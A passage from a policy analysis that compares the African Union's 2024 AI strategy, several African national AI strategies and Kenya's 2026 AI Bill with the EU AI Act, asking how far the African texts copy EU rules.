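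UNESCO was the outside organisation most closely involved. It belonged to the task force that guided the drafting, as did the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The final text credits UNESCO with technical support and lists several of its staff as contributors, and the May draft also credited it with financial support. The acknowledgements name nobody from an EU institution, though individual experts may have brought knowledge of EU law to the drafting.

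### Changes between the draft and the final text

The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, shows what the drafters changed in the last two months.

| Subject | May 2024 draft | July 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | One mention, in a survey of international rules | The same passage, plus a mention as an example of best practice |
| Model rules for member states | States can adapt them to their needs | The same, but "drawing on global and regional experiences" |
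| Privacy | No mention of privacy by design | Privacy by design and by default among the recommended actions |
| AI surveillance | Recommendation to regulate it effectively | Recommendation removed, though unlawful surveillance remains on the list of risks |
| Advice to the AU and governments | A regional AI observatory | An advisory board |
| Cost of the Strategy | "ZZZ million", a placeholder | No figure |

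The new mention of the AI Act comes in a sentence about learning from best practices in Africa and elsewhere. The sentence cites the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act, and AI regulation in the United Kingdom as examples. Only the EU's AI Act was a law, since Canada's was a bill and the United Kingdom had no general AI law. Akana and King'ori and Unver all leave out the Canadian and British examples when they summarise this sentence, which makes the Strategy look more European than it is.

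On surveillance, the revision moved the text away from EU law. The May draft recommended regulating AI surveillance, particularly where it hampers groups that defend other people's rights, although it had no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification by police. The drafters deleted the surveillance recommendation, one of the closest to the Act's content, while citing the Act more often.

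The added words about privacy resemble Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection "by design and by default". This is only weak evidence of copying, because the idea of privacy by design began in Canada in the 1990s and is now common in data-protection policy worldwide.

### References to the EU, the OECD and UNESCO

The final text refers to all three organisations, but it uses them for different purposes.

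| Source | What the Strategy uses it for |
|---|---|
| AI Act | An example of regional regulation with a "risk-based approach"; an example of best practice |
| Other EU sources | A forecast of AI investment in the EU; a comparison of Africa's AI sector with other regions; a count of 686 AI programmes in European public services; the EU as one of many forums that discuss AI |
| OECD | A figure for the growth of US investment; the OECD Recommendation as a set of standards; its AI policy observatory; the OECD as a forum |
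| UNESCO | The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as a "global regulatory framework"; methods for assessing a country's readiness and a system's ethical impact; a survey of needs in 32 African countries; guidance on AI in education; training for judges, journalism educators and officials |

The strategy cites the EU mostly for statistics, whereas it recommends UNESCO's tools to governments. Its main passage on the AI Act is two sentences long and doesn't mention the Act's risk tiers, bans or rules for general-purpose models. The passage also describes the Act as part of a package for trustworthy AI "in the Eurozone", although the Act applies in every EU country, including those that don't use the euro. This mistake suggests that the drafters were not working closely from the Act.

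### Did the AU copy the AI Act?

The Strategy clearly meets two of the five criteria for copying. It came late enough to copy from the Act, since the Commission's proposal was by then three years old and the European Parliament had approved the final Act in March 2024. It also cites the Act by name.

The Strategy's wording offers little evidence of copying from the EU. It defines AI as "computer systems that can simulate the processes of natural intelligence exhibited by humans", followed by a long list of abilities, including learning, planning and creativity. This is closer to UNESCO's idea of systems that resemble intelligent behaviour than to the AI Act's definition of a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs. The Strategy's definition ends with "objectives identified by humans", which resembles "human-defined objectives" in the OECD's 2019 definition. The Commission's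 2021 proposal also used the OECD phrase, so the similarity is not specific evidence of EU influence.

The Strategy's structure offers even less evidence of copying. It contains no banned practices, list of high-risk uses, conformity assessment or fines, and it does not divide duties between providers and deployers. The term "high-risk" occurs once, in a proposal to reward citizens who find problems in AI systems. The Strategy does recommend "risk-based regulations", a phrase that may come from the AI Act, which is the only law it describes in those terms. But it does not explain how a government should grade risks or what should follow from each grade.

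Both texts include sandboxes and public registers. The AI Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database. Both tools existed before the Act; Britain's financial regulator, for example, opened a sandbox in 2016.

UNESCO is a more likely source than the EU for the Strategy's main ethical provisions. The AU recommends UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment by name and does not mention the fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. The Strategy also draws on African human-rights law, citing a resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that calls on states to keep AI under human control and to make this a human-rights principle. The African Commission adopted it in February 2021, two months before the EU published its proposal for the AI Act, so African demands for human oversight cannot all come from the Act.

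The evidence therefore supports awareness of the AI Act and perhaps the borrowing of one general idea, but no legal transplant.

### Four kinds of risk instead of four tiers

The Strategy sorts risks into four groups by the kind of harm. These groups could be mistaken for the AI Act's four tiers, which sort AI systems by how strictly the law should treat them.

- Environmental risks include energy use, the water needed to cool data centres, and electronic waste.
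- System-level risks are bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
- Structural risks include job losses, wider gaps between men and women, unequal access to AI, and harm to intellectual property.
- Risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation, foreign influence, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

The AI Act, for example, normally classes a program that screens job applicants as high-risk, so its provider will have to test it, document it and arrange for human oversight once those duties apply. Under the Strategy, the same program may raise a system-level risk of bias and a structural risk of excluding women from work. The Strategy's categories cover more of the possible harms but do not specify what the developer should do about them.

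The AI Act also has little on some of the harms, such as water use and electronic waste, and none of its tiers deals with the appropriation of a community's traditional knowledge. A government that used the AU's categories to write a law would need to add its own rules for deciding which systems to restrict.

### What it contains on the most capable models

The vocabulary of frontier risk is almost absent from the African Union's final text:

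- "Foundation model" and "catastrophic" do not appear.
- "General-purpose" appears only in the list of abbreviations, as part of "general purpose technology".
- "Frontier" appears only in two footnotes, which cite a report on generative AI and productivity by the consulting firm McKinsey and a British government paper.
- "Existential" appears once, in a recommendation that the AU Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI".
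- "Generative" appears often, mostly in connection with disinformation, privacy, copyright and education. One passage estimates that generative AI could add $110–220 billion a year to African GDP.
- "Safety" appears throughout, usually together with "security".

The AU strategy defines AI safety narrowly, mostly as cybersecurity. In its chapter on the subject, safe and secure AI means preventing unauthorised access and data breaches, and having operators find and fix any breach quickly. The definition does not include testing models for dangerous abilities, which the EU's AI Act requires for models with systemic risk.

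The chapter then lists wider threats from generative AI, including cyberattacks, fraud, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical dangers as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. It credits this list to an annex of a British government discussion paper on frontier AI, so its stated source on the topic closest to frontier risk is British rather than from the EU. The chapter also warns that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to arm itself in response to the other. The AI Act does not cover this danger because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

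The AU recommends a regional, independent AI Ethics Board that could cover large models. It would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant impact on African societies. In one respect this goes further than the AI Act, which requires providers to notify the Commission of the largest models but not to get permission to build them. The board is more like a medical research ethics committee than the EU's AI Office. The Strategy does not specify how large a system must be, whether the board could refuse an application, or what would happen to a developer who never applied.

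Its practical reach would also be limited. The Strategy identifies the lack of powerful computers for training large models as one of Africa's main barriers. The companies that train the most capable models are outside Africa, and a non-binding AU policy gives them no reason to submit their plans to the board.

The May draft already included the proposal for the board and the sentence on existential risk, except that the African Union then planned a new African Alliance on AI to act as a political bloc in these debates. The final text gives that task to the AU Commission and a coordination mechanism under it. Neither version explains what the existential risks are or proposes any rule to reduce them.

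### Development, languages and control over computing

Much of the Strategy has no counterpart in the AI Act because it concerns how to obtain AI and use it for development. The AU ties the Strategy's aims to Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan, and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Strategy's first principle, "Local First", is that AI in Africa should above all address African problems such as food security, health care and access to clean energy.

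Languages are an example of this difference in priorities. The AU recommends investing in language technology for African languages, including digitising material in languages with little data. The strategy treats the dominance of English in generative AI as a threat to African cultures as well as a technical shortcoming. A product-safety law like the AI Act can require developers to use suitable data, but it does not create datasets for languages that lack them.

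The Strategy also reports that Africa has about 15% of the world's population but only 1.8% of its large data centres, and that existing centres meet about 10% of the continent's demand for computing power. The AU therefore recommends investing in data centres, cloud computing and reliable electricity. It wants African governments and companies to provide most of the money so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities" that do not depend on foreigners. It also wants African countries to manage their own data, and proposes a regional instrument for moving data across borders within Africa.

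The contrast with Europe arises partly from comparing a strategy with a law. The EU also spends public money on AI and computing, under policies separate from the AI Act. The Strategy mentions two of them, the AI Innovation Package and the Coordinated Plan on AI. The AU's emphasis on computing therefore does not show that it rejected the European approach. Its concerns about indigenous knowledge, local languages and dependence on foreign technology are better evidence of African authorship, since they appear throughout the principles, the account of risks and the recommended actions.

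### A criticism based on democratic participation

Unver criticises both the AU strategy and the AI Act for giving citizens too little influence, rather than criticising the AU for copying too much from the Act. The AI Act gives people a right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86). Both rights help individuals after something has happened to them. Officials, companies and experts make the decisions on conformity assessment, technical standards and monitoring, and citizens have no direct say in them. The Act also creates an advisory forum, but its advice is not binding.

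Unver argues that the AU should therefore not use the Act as a blueprint. He proposes "civic spaces" in which ordinary people would discuss how to govern AI and give policymakers a collective position. He thinks the AU treats governance as a protection to add after AI has spread, when the AU should involve the public from the start. Otherwise, he warns, governments may impose a foreign system from the top down, and may also bring in the values of foreign developers.

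The Strategy provides for more public participation than this criticism suggests. The AU recommends open consultations on national strategies, impact assessments that can include affected communities, and public registers with a route for complaints. But these are only recommendations, and none gives citizens a share in deciding standards or in approving particular systems, so Unver's central objection stands.

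Unver's account of how closely the Strategy resembles the AI Act is less reliable. He writes that the Strategy recommends tools similar to the Act's, including certification bodies, but the final text does not mention certification bodies. He attributes the same list of tools to the AUDA-NEPAD roadmap, so he may have carried it over from there. He rejects the Act as a blueprint, but he also wants the AU to add conformity assessment, certification and audits, which would bring it closer to the Act than the Strategy does.

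### Since July 2024

The AU planned to carry out the Strategy in two phases. In the first, covering 2025 and 2026, it is to set up governance frameworks, help governments write national strategies, raise money and create the advisory board. A review that could revise the Strategy is due in 2027, and the main projects are to start in 2028.

The best-known African text on AI since then is the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which African governments endorsed in April 2025 at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. It emphasizes investment, and its most prominent commitment is a planned $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. Like the Strategy, the declaration is a political commitment and not a law.

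The AU also wants more influence over global rules. Its Strategy notes that developed countries host most of the meetings on AI and that travel costs keep many Africans away. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) says the meeting was meant to broaden a discussion in which countries with less AI capacity have had limited influence.

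The AU's commitment to develop model legislation that member states can adapt is the most important part of its plan for the spread of EU rules. The Strategy is too general for a parliament to copy into law, but a model law would give ministries with few specialist drafters ready-made definitions, duties and penalties. A model law based on the AI Act could bring EU rules to many countries at once, while one based on UNESCO's work and African human-rights law would give governments an alternative to copying the EU.

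## National strategies: Mauritius, Rwanda, Ghana and Senegal

The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 African countries that had adopted a national AI strategy or policy by April 2026, just under a third of the African Union's 55 members. None of these strategies and policies has the force of law.

Other counts differ slightly. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) counted 15 national documents in September 2025, comprising 12 strategies and three policies. *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Policy Response in a World Dominated by Big Tech* (Smith) named 16 countries as of July 2025. Smith's list includes Namibia and Cameroon, which the OECD omits, but leaves out Libya, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. The OECD also lists Lesotho twice, once as an adopter and once as still working on its strategy. The total is between 16 and 19, depending on how one treats these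 cases.

Of the 17 African countries on the OECD's list, only Mauritius (2018) and Egypt (2020) published an AI strategy before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The other 15 adopted theirs in 2022 or later, so their drafters could have used the proposal, but they could also have used the UNESCO or OECD recommendations. The dates alone therefore do not show that the EU influenced these strategies.

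| Country | Current text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | National AI Strategy 2025–2030 | Launched in April 2026 |
| Rwanda | National AI Policy | Cabinet approved it in April 2023 |
| Ghana | National AI Strategy 2025–2035 | Cabinet approved it in February 2026; launched in April |
| Senegal | National AI strategy and roadmap | Adopted in 2023 |
| Libya | Strategy for 2026–2030 and an ethics charter | Government announced both in June 2026 |
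| Zimbabwe | Strategy for 2026–2030 and an AI charter | Strategy adopted in 2026; Cabinet approved the charter in November |
| Gabon | Strategy for 2026–2030 | Draft |

### Mauritius before and after the AI Act

Mauritius's 2018 strategy predates the AI Act and the OECD and UNESCO recommendations. According to Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a working group under the Secretary to the Cabinet produced it after one month of consultations. The group hoped AI would help with falling productivity and an ageing population, and concentrated on manufacturing, health care, agriculture, financial technology and transport.

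The Commonwealth's policy database, which records which countries' policies a document mirrors, names Canada in its entry on Mauritius' AI strategy. *Decoding Mauritius' National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, by Hadebe and Chetty, connects the strategy's recommendations to national development plans such as Mauritius Vision 2030. Any EU influence must have come from older law or policy. One possible route is data protection law. Mauritius passed its Data Protection Act in 2017, a year after the EU adopted the GDPR, and the strategy proposed a group to amend data protection law.

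The strategy's other legal proposals had little in common with the later AI Act. The working group wanted a permanent ethics committee, but it also wanted to update rules that held back mobile payments and crowdfunding. Little came of the strategy. According to the OECD's policy database, it had no dedicated funding or robust implementation plan, and L'Express, a Mauritian newspaper, reports that the proposed AI council never received statutory authority.

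Mauritius launched a new strategy, the *National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, in April 2026, when its drafters could consult the finished AI Act. The strategy compares four models of regulation: the EU's single law for all sectors, China's targeted rules for particular technologies, the United States' decentralised and voluntary standards, and the United Kingdom's flexible principles. It also names India and Singapore as countries whose experience it draws on.

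After this comparison, the government decided against following the EU for now. The strategy recommends a set of common principles "rather than immediately enacting a single, rigid AI Act". Existing regulators, such as the central bank and the Data Protection Commissioner, would issue guidelines for their own fields, and a National AI Council would coordinate them. The strategy describes this as a blend of the EU's consistency on rights and the UK's flexibility, but its structure is much closer to the British model.

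The strategy describes its approach as "risk-proportionate", but the governance chapter defines no risk levels and lists no banned or high-risk uses. Its nine ethical principles draw on guidance from two Mauritian bodies, the Financial Services Commission and the Higher Education Commission. On fairness, the strategy calls for developers to test for bias and use representative data. On privacy, it refers to the Data Protection Act and calls for the commissioner to publish templates for data protection impact assessments. This type of assessment is found in the GDPR and differs from the fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act.

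The same chapter calls for logging training data, prompts and outputs, and for protecting models against attack. These measures apply to AI in general, and the chapter does not treat the most capable models separately.

Mauritius proposes using AI to analyse crime patterns for "predictive prevention", with drug trafficking as one target. The EU's AI Act bans some predictions of whether a particular person will commit a crime, but not forecasts of where crime is likely to happen. The Mauritian strategy requires respect for privacy and human rights in this area but does not distinguish between the two kinds of prediction.

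The main outside adviser was the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP (2026) describes its own role as central and says the consultations followed its method for writing AI strategies, which starts with assessing the country's readiness and continues with workshops. Under international cooperation, the strategy gives the foreign and technology ministries the task of aligning with the principles of the AU, the OECD and UNESCO, but does not mention alignment with the EU.

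The pressure to align may come from business instead. The commentary in L'Express argues that Mauritius must show a "credible, compatible governance framework" or lose its reputation as a trusted gateway. A country could meet that demand without copying any particular foreign law.

### Rwanda's policy and its AI agency

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*. This was two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act and eleven months before the European Parliament approved the final text, so Rwandan drafters could have copied only from an unfinished EU law.

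The public summary of Rwanda's AI policy, *The National AI Policy* (Ministry of ICT and Innovation, 2023), credits three outside supporters: FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ; The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Rwanda, part of a network run by the World Economic Forum. The World Economic Forum says the centre helped bring "international insights" into the policy. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops.

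The summary does not mention the EU. It lists international bodies through which Rwanda wants to help shape AI principles, including the OECD, UNESCO, the World Bank, UNDP and the African Union. It also lists the PDPC, the abbreviation of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, and its table of abbreviations includes Singapore's National AI Office. Singapore is the only foreign state whose AI or data regulators appear in the text. Germany's support may have brought European ideas into the process, but no EU rule is visible in the summary.

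The policy has no risk tiers. Five of its six priority areas concern skills, computing, data, and the adoption of AI by government and business. The sixth is a set of ethics guidelines written by the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority. To put them into practice, the government planned to:

- give digital officers in ministries responsibility for AI ethics
- test AI systems in regulatory sandboxes
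- hold an annual public consultation
- revise the guidelines every three years

The summary relies on existing data protection law, which requires cloud companies to register with the supervisory authority. It leaves fairness to the ethics guidelines. It treats large-scale computing as something Rwanda needs more of and proposes no controls on advanced models.

The policy also called for a Responsible AI Office within the ministry. *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the country approved its first institution devoted entirely to AI. The article's headline calls it the first in Africa, although Egypt already had a National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which published that country's strategy in 2020. The AI Act requires EU countries to designate authorities to enforce it, but they can use existing ones. Rwanda had also planned a dedicated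 office three years earlier, so the new agency is not a sign that it copied the EU.

The Rwandan text closest to the AI Act is the National Bank of Rwanda's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026). The regulator tells banks and other financial firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment" before using a high-risk one. The guidelines also cover data quality, model validation and continuous monitoring. Article 27 of the AI Act similarly requires deployers that use AI for credit scoring to carry out an assessment. But Canada's government has had a tool called an "algorithmic impact assessment" since 2019, and terms such as "risk appetite" and "model validation" are standard in banking supervision. The EU's high-risk category may have influenced the guidelines, but banking practice explains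 much of their content equally well.

The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework* reports that the government plans to cover AI in a revision of its broader law on information and communication technology, along with guidelines on privacy, transparency and fairness. Officials want to avoid the delays of the previous law, which took from 2008 to 2016 to pass.

### Ghana's two strategies and its planned bill

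Ghana has written two strategies under different governments. The first, the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation's *Ghana National AI Strategy*, covered 2023 to 2033. Its supporters included GIZ's FAIR Forward, The Future Society, and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development. FAIR Forward and The Future Society also worked on Rwanda's policy, so similarities between the Rwandan and Ghanaian texts may come from shared advisers.

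These advisers connected African officials with Asian policymakers as well as with Europe. GIZ (2025) and a network of African and Asian policymakers supported a playbook on AI policy that covers Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, India and Indonesia.

The second strategy, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) by Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, covers 2025 to 2035. Engmann (2026) reported the Cabinet's approval in February 2026 and said the strategy aims to build local capacity and ensure fairness, transparency and accountability. These principles are too common to be evidence of copying from the EU. President John Mahama launched the strategy in Accra on 24 April. According to the ministry's *Ghana launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026), he said Ghana would design and govern new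 technologies and not just consume them.

UN agencies worked with the Ghanaian government while it prepared the strategy, but their effect on the text is less clear than in Mauritius. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* reports that UN bodies and GIZ supported Ghana's consultations on the earlier plans. UNDP helped run a three-day AI course for ministers in July 2025, when the new strategy was still a draft (UNDP 2025). UNESCO assessed the country's readiness for AI, but the public meeting on the results took place on 31 March 2026, according to the Telecoms Chamber's *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026). By then the Cabinet had approved the strategy, so the meeting itself came too late to change it.

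The government also plans an Emerging Technologies Bill. TechAfrica News (2026) reports that the bill is meant to give the responsible use of AI a legal basis. Its title suggests a wider scope than the AI Act, which covers only AI. The announcement, made around the launch of the strategy, did not settle whether Ghana would adopt risk tiers, conformity assessments or rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers would have to settle these questions in a bill, which would make it much easier to compare with EU law than either strategy.

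### Senegal

Senegal adopted its strategy in 2023, so its drafters could have consulted the EU's proposal. Outside accounts of Senegal's AI policy mostly describe measures to build capacity. The OECD mentions a national data centre, a supercomputer and AI training for the population, and Munga and Quansah note that the strategy gives priority to AI in local languages. The AI Act has no equivalent of these programmes.

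The one shared element is a regulatory sandbox. The OECD reports that Senegal is considering one as part of its start-up policy, though it was not yet operating in spring 2026. The AI Act requires EU countries to provide sandboxes, but the African Union also recommends them. Neither account covers which foreign texts the strategy cites or who paid for it, so it is unclear whether its wording draws on the EU's.

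Senegal has had no AI law to make its strategy legally binding. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) groups it with Ghana and Nigeria as countries that were making progress on AI policy but lacked enforceable laws. Senegal's data-protection law offers individuals more concrete protection, and the regulator has already used its powers against facial recognition.

### Ethics charters and the role of the United Nations

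Libya and Zimbabwe adopted AI ethics charters in 2026. Whitehead (2026), in *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*, reports that Prime Minister Abdulhamid Dbaiba announced Libya's charter and strategy in June. The strategy has 35 initiatives. Dbaiba leads the Government of National Unity in Tripoli, which does not control the whole country, so the charter and strategy may have little effect in the east. Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved its charter in November. Whitehead (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, describes it as a set of ethical principles to guide the country's 2026–2030 strategy.

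A charter of principles resembles UNESCO's Recommendation more than the AI Act. The resemblance is only weak evidence of a UNESCO origin, because the OECD, the African Union and the EU have also published ethical principles.

Gabon is a somewhat clearer case of UN involvement. Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, reports that officials and development partners reviewed the draft in November, and the article's tags suggest that UNDP was one of them. Reviewing a draft is a smaller role than UNDP had in Mauritius, where its method shaped the whole consultation.

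UN agencies therefore had a more visible part than the EU in several of these strategies, especially the Mauritian one. The same cannot be said of all seven countries, because Germany's development agency was more prominent in Rwanda and in Ghana's first strategy, and the origins of the Libyan and Zimbabwean charters are uncertain. The EU can also influence the content of strategies that UN agencies support. Mauritius, for example, worked with UNDP and still studied the EU's model in detail.

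### Why strategies are weak evidence of copying

Most strategies contain few rules precise enough to copy, so little in them will match the AI Act's 113 articles. Munga and Quansah explain that a strategy usually sets a direction and a plan for reaching it, while a policy sets more specific guidelines. But they found that African strategies and policies do much the same thing in practice. Both tend to choose sectors, most often agriculture, government services and health, and then list what the country needs to use AI there, such as skilled people and data.

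A lack of matches therefore does not prove that a country has rejected EU rules, because a government may write a strategy about farming and skills and later copy the AI Act into a bill. Strategies are better evidence of who advised a government, which countries it studied and what it hoped to achieve. Mauritius is unusual in stating which regulatory models it considered and why it did not want an AI Act yet.

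At a meeting of African ministers and other policymakers in Kigali in April 2025, participants cautioned against "copy-pasting" and said that policies should fit national circumstances. Munga and Quansah report that the warning came up in a discussion of aligning national policies with the African Union's strategy. It was therefore at least partly about African governments copying the AU or each other, not only Europe.

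Few of the principles in these documents have become law. *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (Le360, 2026) reports the results of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which uses indicators to track whether countries have rules on various aspects of AI. Fully binding rules covered 4.68% of the African indicators, and nearly 80% had no specific regulation.

The phrase "risk-based" in a national strategy is weak evidence of copying from the AI Act. The term is strongly associated with the Act, but African officials also meet it elsewhere. In March 2026 the OECD held a workshop on AI governance in Nairobi, with French and British support, for representatives of 12 African countries. Its conclusions favour stricter oversight for uses such as health care, justice and biometric identification, much like the EU's high-risk tier. They also include advice that governments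 do not need a comprehensive AI law right away and that strengthening existing laws is often more practical. A government that promises "risk-based regulation" after such a workshop could be planning a version of the AI Act or a few new guidelines from its existing regulators.

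## Kenya's AI Bill and Ethiopia's draft law

Kenya and Ethiopia have gone beyond strategies and drafted general AI laws, but neither was in force in December 2026. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill is before the Senate, the upper house of parliament, and the Senate committee that examined it has recommended dropping it. Ethiopia's law is still a draft, and no official text appears to be public.

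In Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write that both drafts adopt the EU's risk-based approach, banning systems that pose unacceptable risks and setting requirements for less dangerous ones. The Kenyan bill broadly fits this description, and it takes several definitions and the names of the risk tiers from the EU. But it has no list of banned practices and no rules for general-purpose models, and it adds duties and prison terms that the AI Act does not contain.

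### How the Kenyan Bill came about

Kenya's first proposal for an AI law relied on licensing, unlike the AI Act. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya drafted a bill to create a society that would license and regulate robotics and AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists the draft's five principles, which include public good, human safety and accountability. According to *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024), practitioners strongly opposed the bill as punitive, bureaucratic and badly timed, and it had not got beyond a petition to parliament.

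The government then adopted a National AI Strategy for 2025–2030. The accounting firm EY (2026) reports that in the strategy, the government acknowledges that Kenya lacks a dedicated legal framework for AI and expects regulation to develop gradually as more of the economy adopts the technology. Planning to regulate gradually does not commit Kenya to the EU's model. CIO Africa's *Kenya tables AI bill proposing regulator, risk rules and penalties* describes the Bill as aligned with both the AI Act and the strategy, but a single law covering every sector is an abrupt step for a country that planned gradual regulation.

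Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the Bill, which was published as Senate Bill No. 4 on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April. Its aims include filling gaps in Kenya's laws on science and data protection and aligning the country with global standards, according to *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026). The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the Senate's official summary, mentions more specific concerns: the originality of academic and creative work, lost jobs, redundant skills and the use of AI by minors. The concern about jobs led to some of the Bill's most distinctive clauses, but no clause deals specifically with minors.

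### Definitions that follow the AI Act

The operative clauses of Kenya's Bill do not mention the EU, so the evidence of copying must come from their wording and structure. Oraro, a Kenyan law firm, has published the clauses with its comments. The closest matches with the AI Act are in the definitions.

| Term | Kenya's Bill | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A "machine-based system or collection of technologies" that operates with "varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" and infers outputs from inputs | A "machine-based system" that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers how to generate outputs |
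| Provider | A person who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service "under their own name or trademark" | The same, but also names public bodies and covers general-purpose models |
| Deployer | A person who puts a system into service or uses it "under their authority", except in a "personal non-professional capacity" | A person or body that uses a system "under its authority", except in a "personal non-professional activity" |

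The definitions of provider and deployer are the best evidence of copying in the Bill. The OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts do not define the two parties this way, so they cannot be the source of the match. The European Commission's 2021 proposal used the term "user" for the deployer, and "deployer" entered the EU text later. The Kenyan drafters therefore worked from a later version of the Act, or from another country's text based on one.

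The Bill's definition of AI is weaker evidence of copying, because most of it matches the OECD's revised definition equally well. However, it puts autonomy and adaptiveness in the main sentence, as the AI Act does but the OECD text does not. The Bill also adds systems that perform tasks "typically requiring human intelligence", with automated decision-making as an example. This could extend the law to programs that apply fixed rules, such as one that rejects every loan application below a set income. The AI Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

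The Bill defines a "user" as anyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by it. Clause 28 requires the user of a system that makes important automated decisions to give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision. Read literally, the clause would require a rejected loan applicant to provide these safeguards as well as receive them. The clause makes sense if "user" has the meaning it had in the EU's 2021 proposal, so the drafters may have combined texts of different ages. The three safeguards match those in Article 22 of the GDPR.

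### Four tiers without a list of bans

Clause 25 classifies AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. These labels come from the Commission's public explanations of the AI Act. The Act's articles ban certain practices and regulate high-risk systems, but do not name the two lower tiers. The drafters may have used a summary of the Act for this clause.

The Bill prohibits every system in the unacceptable category but names none, describing them only as systems that "pose severe threats". A new AI Commissioner would recommend the details, and the Cabinet Secretary for information and communications technology, Kenya's equivalent of a minister, would set them out in regulations. Even if parliament passed the Bill, social scoring and emotion recognition in schools would remain legal under it until those regulations appeared. The regulations could also create exceptions, since clause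 35 makes it an offence to use a prohibited system "except in circumstances prescribed by regulations".

Under the Kenyan Bill, the same minister would define both high-risk and banned uses of AI. In the EU, the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, but a new ban, like the one added in 2026, requires new legislation. Oraro recommends defining each tier, because vague categories could confuse companies. Flexible categories would be easier to update, however, and the Commissioner would have to consider international standards when updating them. The EU's list of bans could therefore enter Kenyan law later through regulations.

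The high-risk category is clearer but potentially very broad. Clause 25 applies it to systems used in "critical sectors", including health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Most of these overlap with Annex III of the AI Act, which mostly lists particular uses within a sector, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and exempts some narrow procedural tasks. The Kenyan clause covers whole sectors, with no such exemption, so it could apply to a program that schedules hospital cleaners.

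Clause 2 of the Bill is narrower. It limits the term to systems that could do serious harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, or to society, and leaves the details to regulations. The cleaning program would probably not meet this definition. The regulations would have to specify which description prevails, and that would determine how many Kenyan businesses have to meet the high-risk duties.

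### Assessments, disclosure and the public register

The Bill's duties cover many of the same subjects as the AI Act but often differ in who must act and when.

| Subject | Kenya's Bill | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on rights | Providers or deployers of any high-risk system assess human rights before deployment | Some deployers of high-risk systems assess fundamental rights before first use |
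| Checks on compliance | The Commissioner's office carries out "conformity audits" | Systems undergo a conformity assessment before sale, usually by the provider itself |
| Records | At least five years, including records of training datasets | Ten years for the provider's technical documentation; at least six months for logs |
| Transparency | Disclosure for every AI system | Disclosure in particular cases, such as chatbots and deepfakes |
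| Public register | The Commissioner keeps a register of high-risk systems | Providers and public-sector deployers enter many high-risk systems in an EU database |
| Sandboxes | Priority for projects that address national priorities | Priority for small companies and start-ups in the EU |

The Bill's human rights impact assessment resembles the assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Both cover more than data protection, and both the Bill and EU law require data protection impact assessments separately. However, the Council of Europe's work on AI also includes human rights impact assessments, and the Bill uses that name instead of the AI Act's "fundamental rights impact assessment". Unlike Article 27, the Bill does not list what the assessment must contain. The resemblance therefore shows little about which text the drafters used.

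The Bill copies the EU's definitions of provider and deployer, but it generally places the same high-risk duties on "a provider or deployer", whereas the AI Act gives most of them to the provider. This could be impractical for Kenyan organisations that buy foreign software. For instance, a clinic using an imported diagnostic tool would be a deployer, and the Bill could require it to keep records of training datasets that only the developer has seen.

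The Bill uses some terms from product-safety law but leaves out much of the system they belong to. The Commissioner's office would conduct "conformity audits" and "post-market surveillance", which fit the AI Act's model of AI as a product that authorities monitor after sale. But the Bill does not require an assessment before sale, provide for approving outside assessors or specify which technical standards an auditor should apply. Regulations could add audit procedures, but without standards a company would have little way of knowing in advance whether its system would pass.

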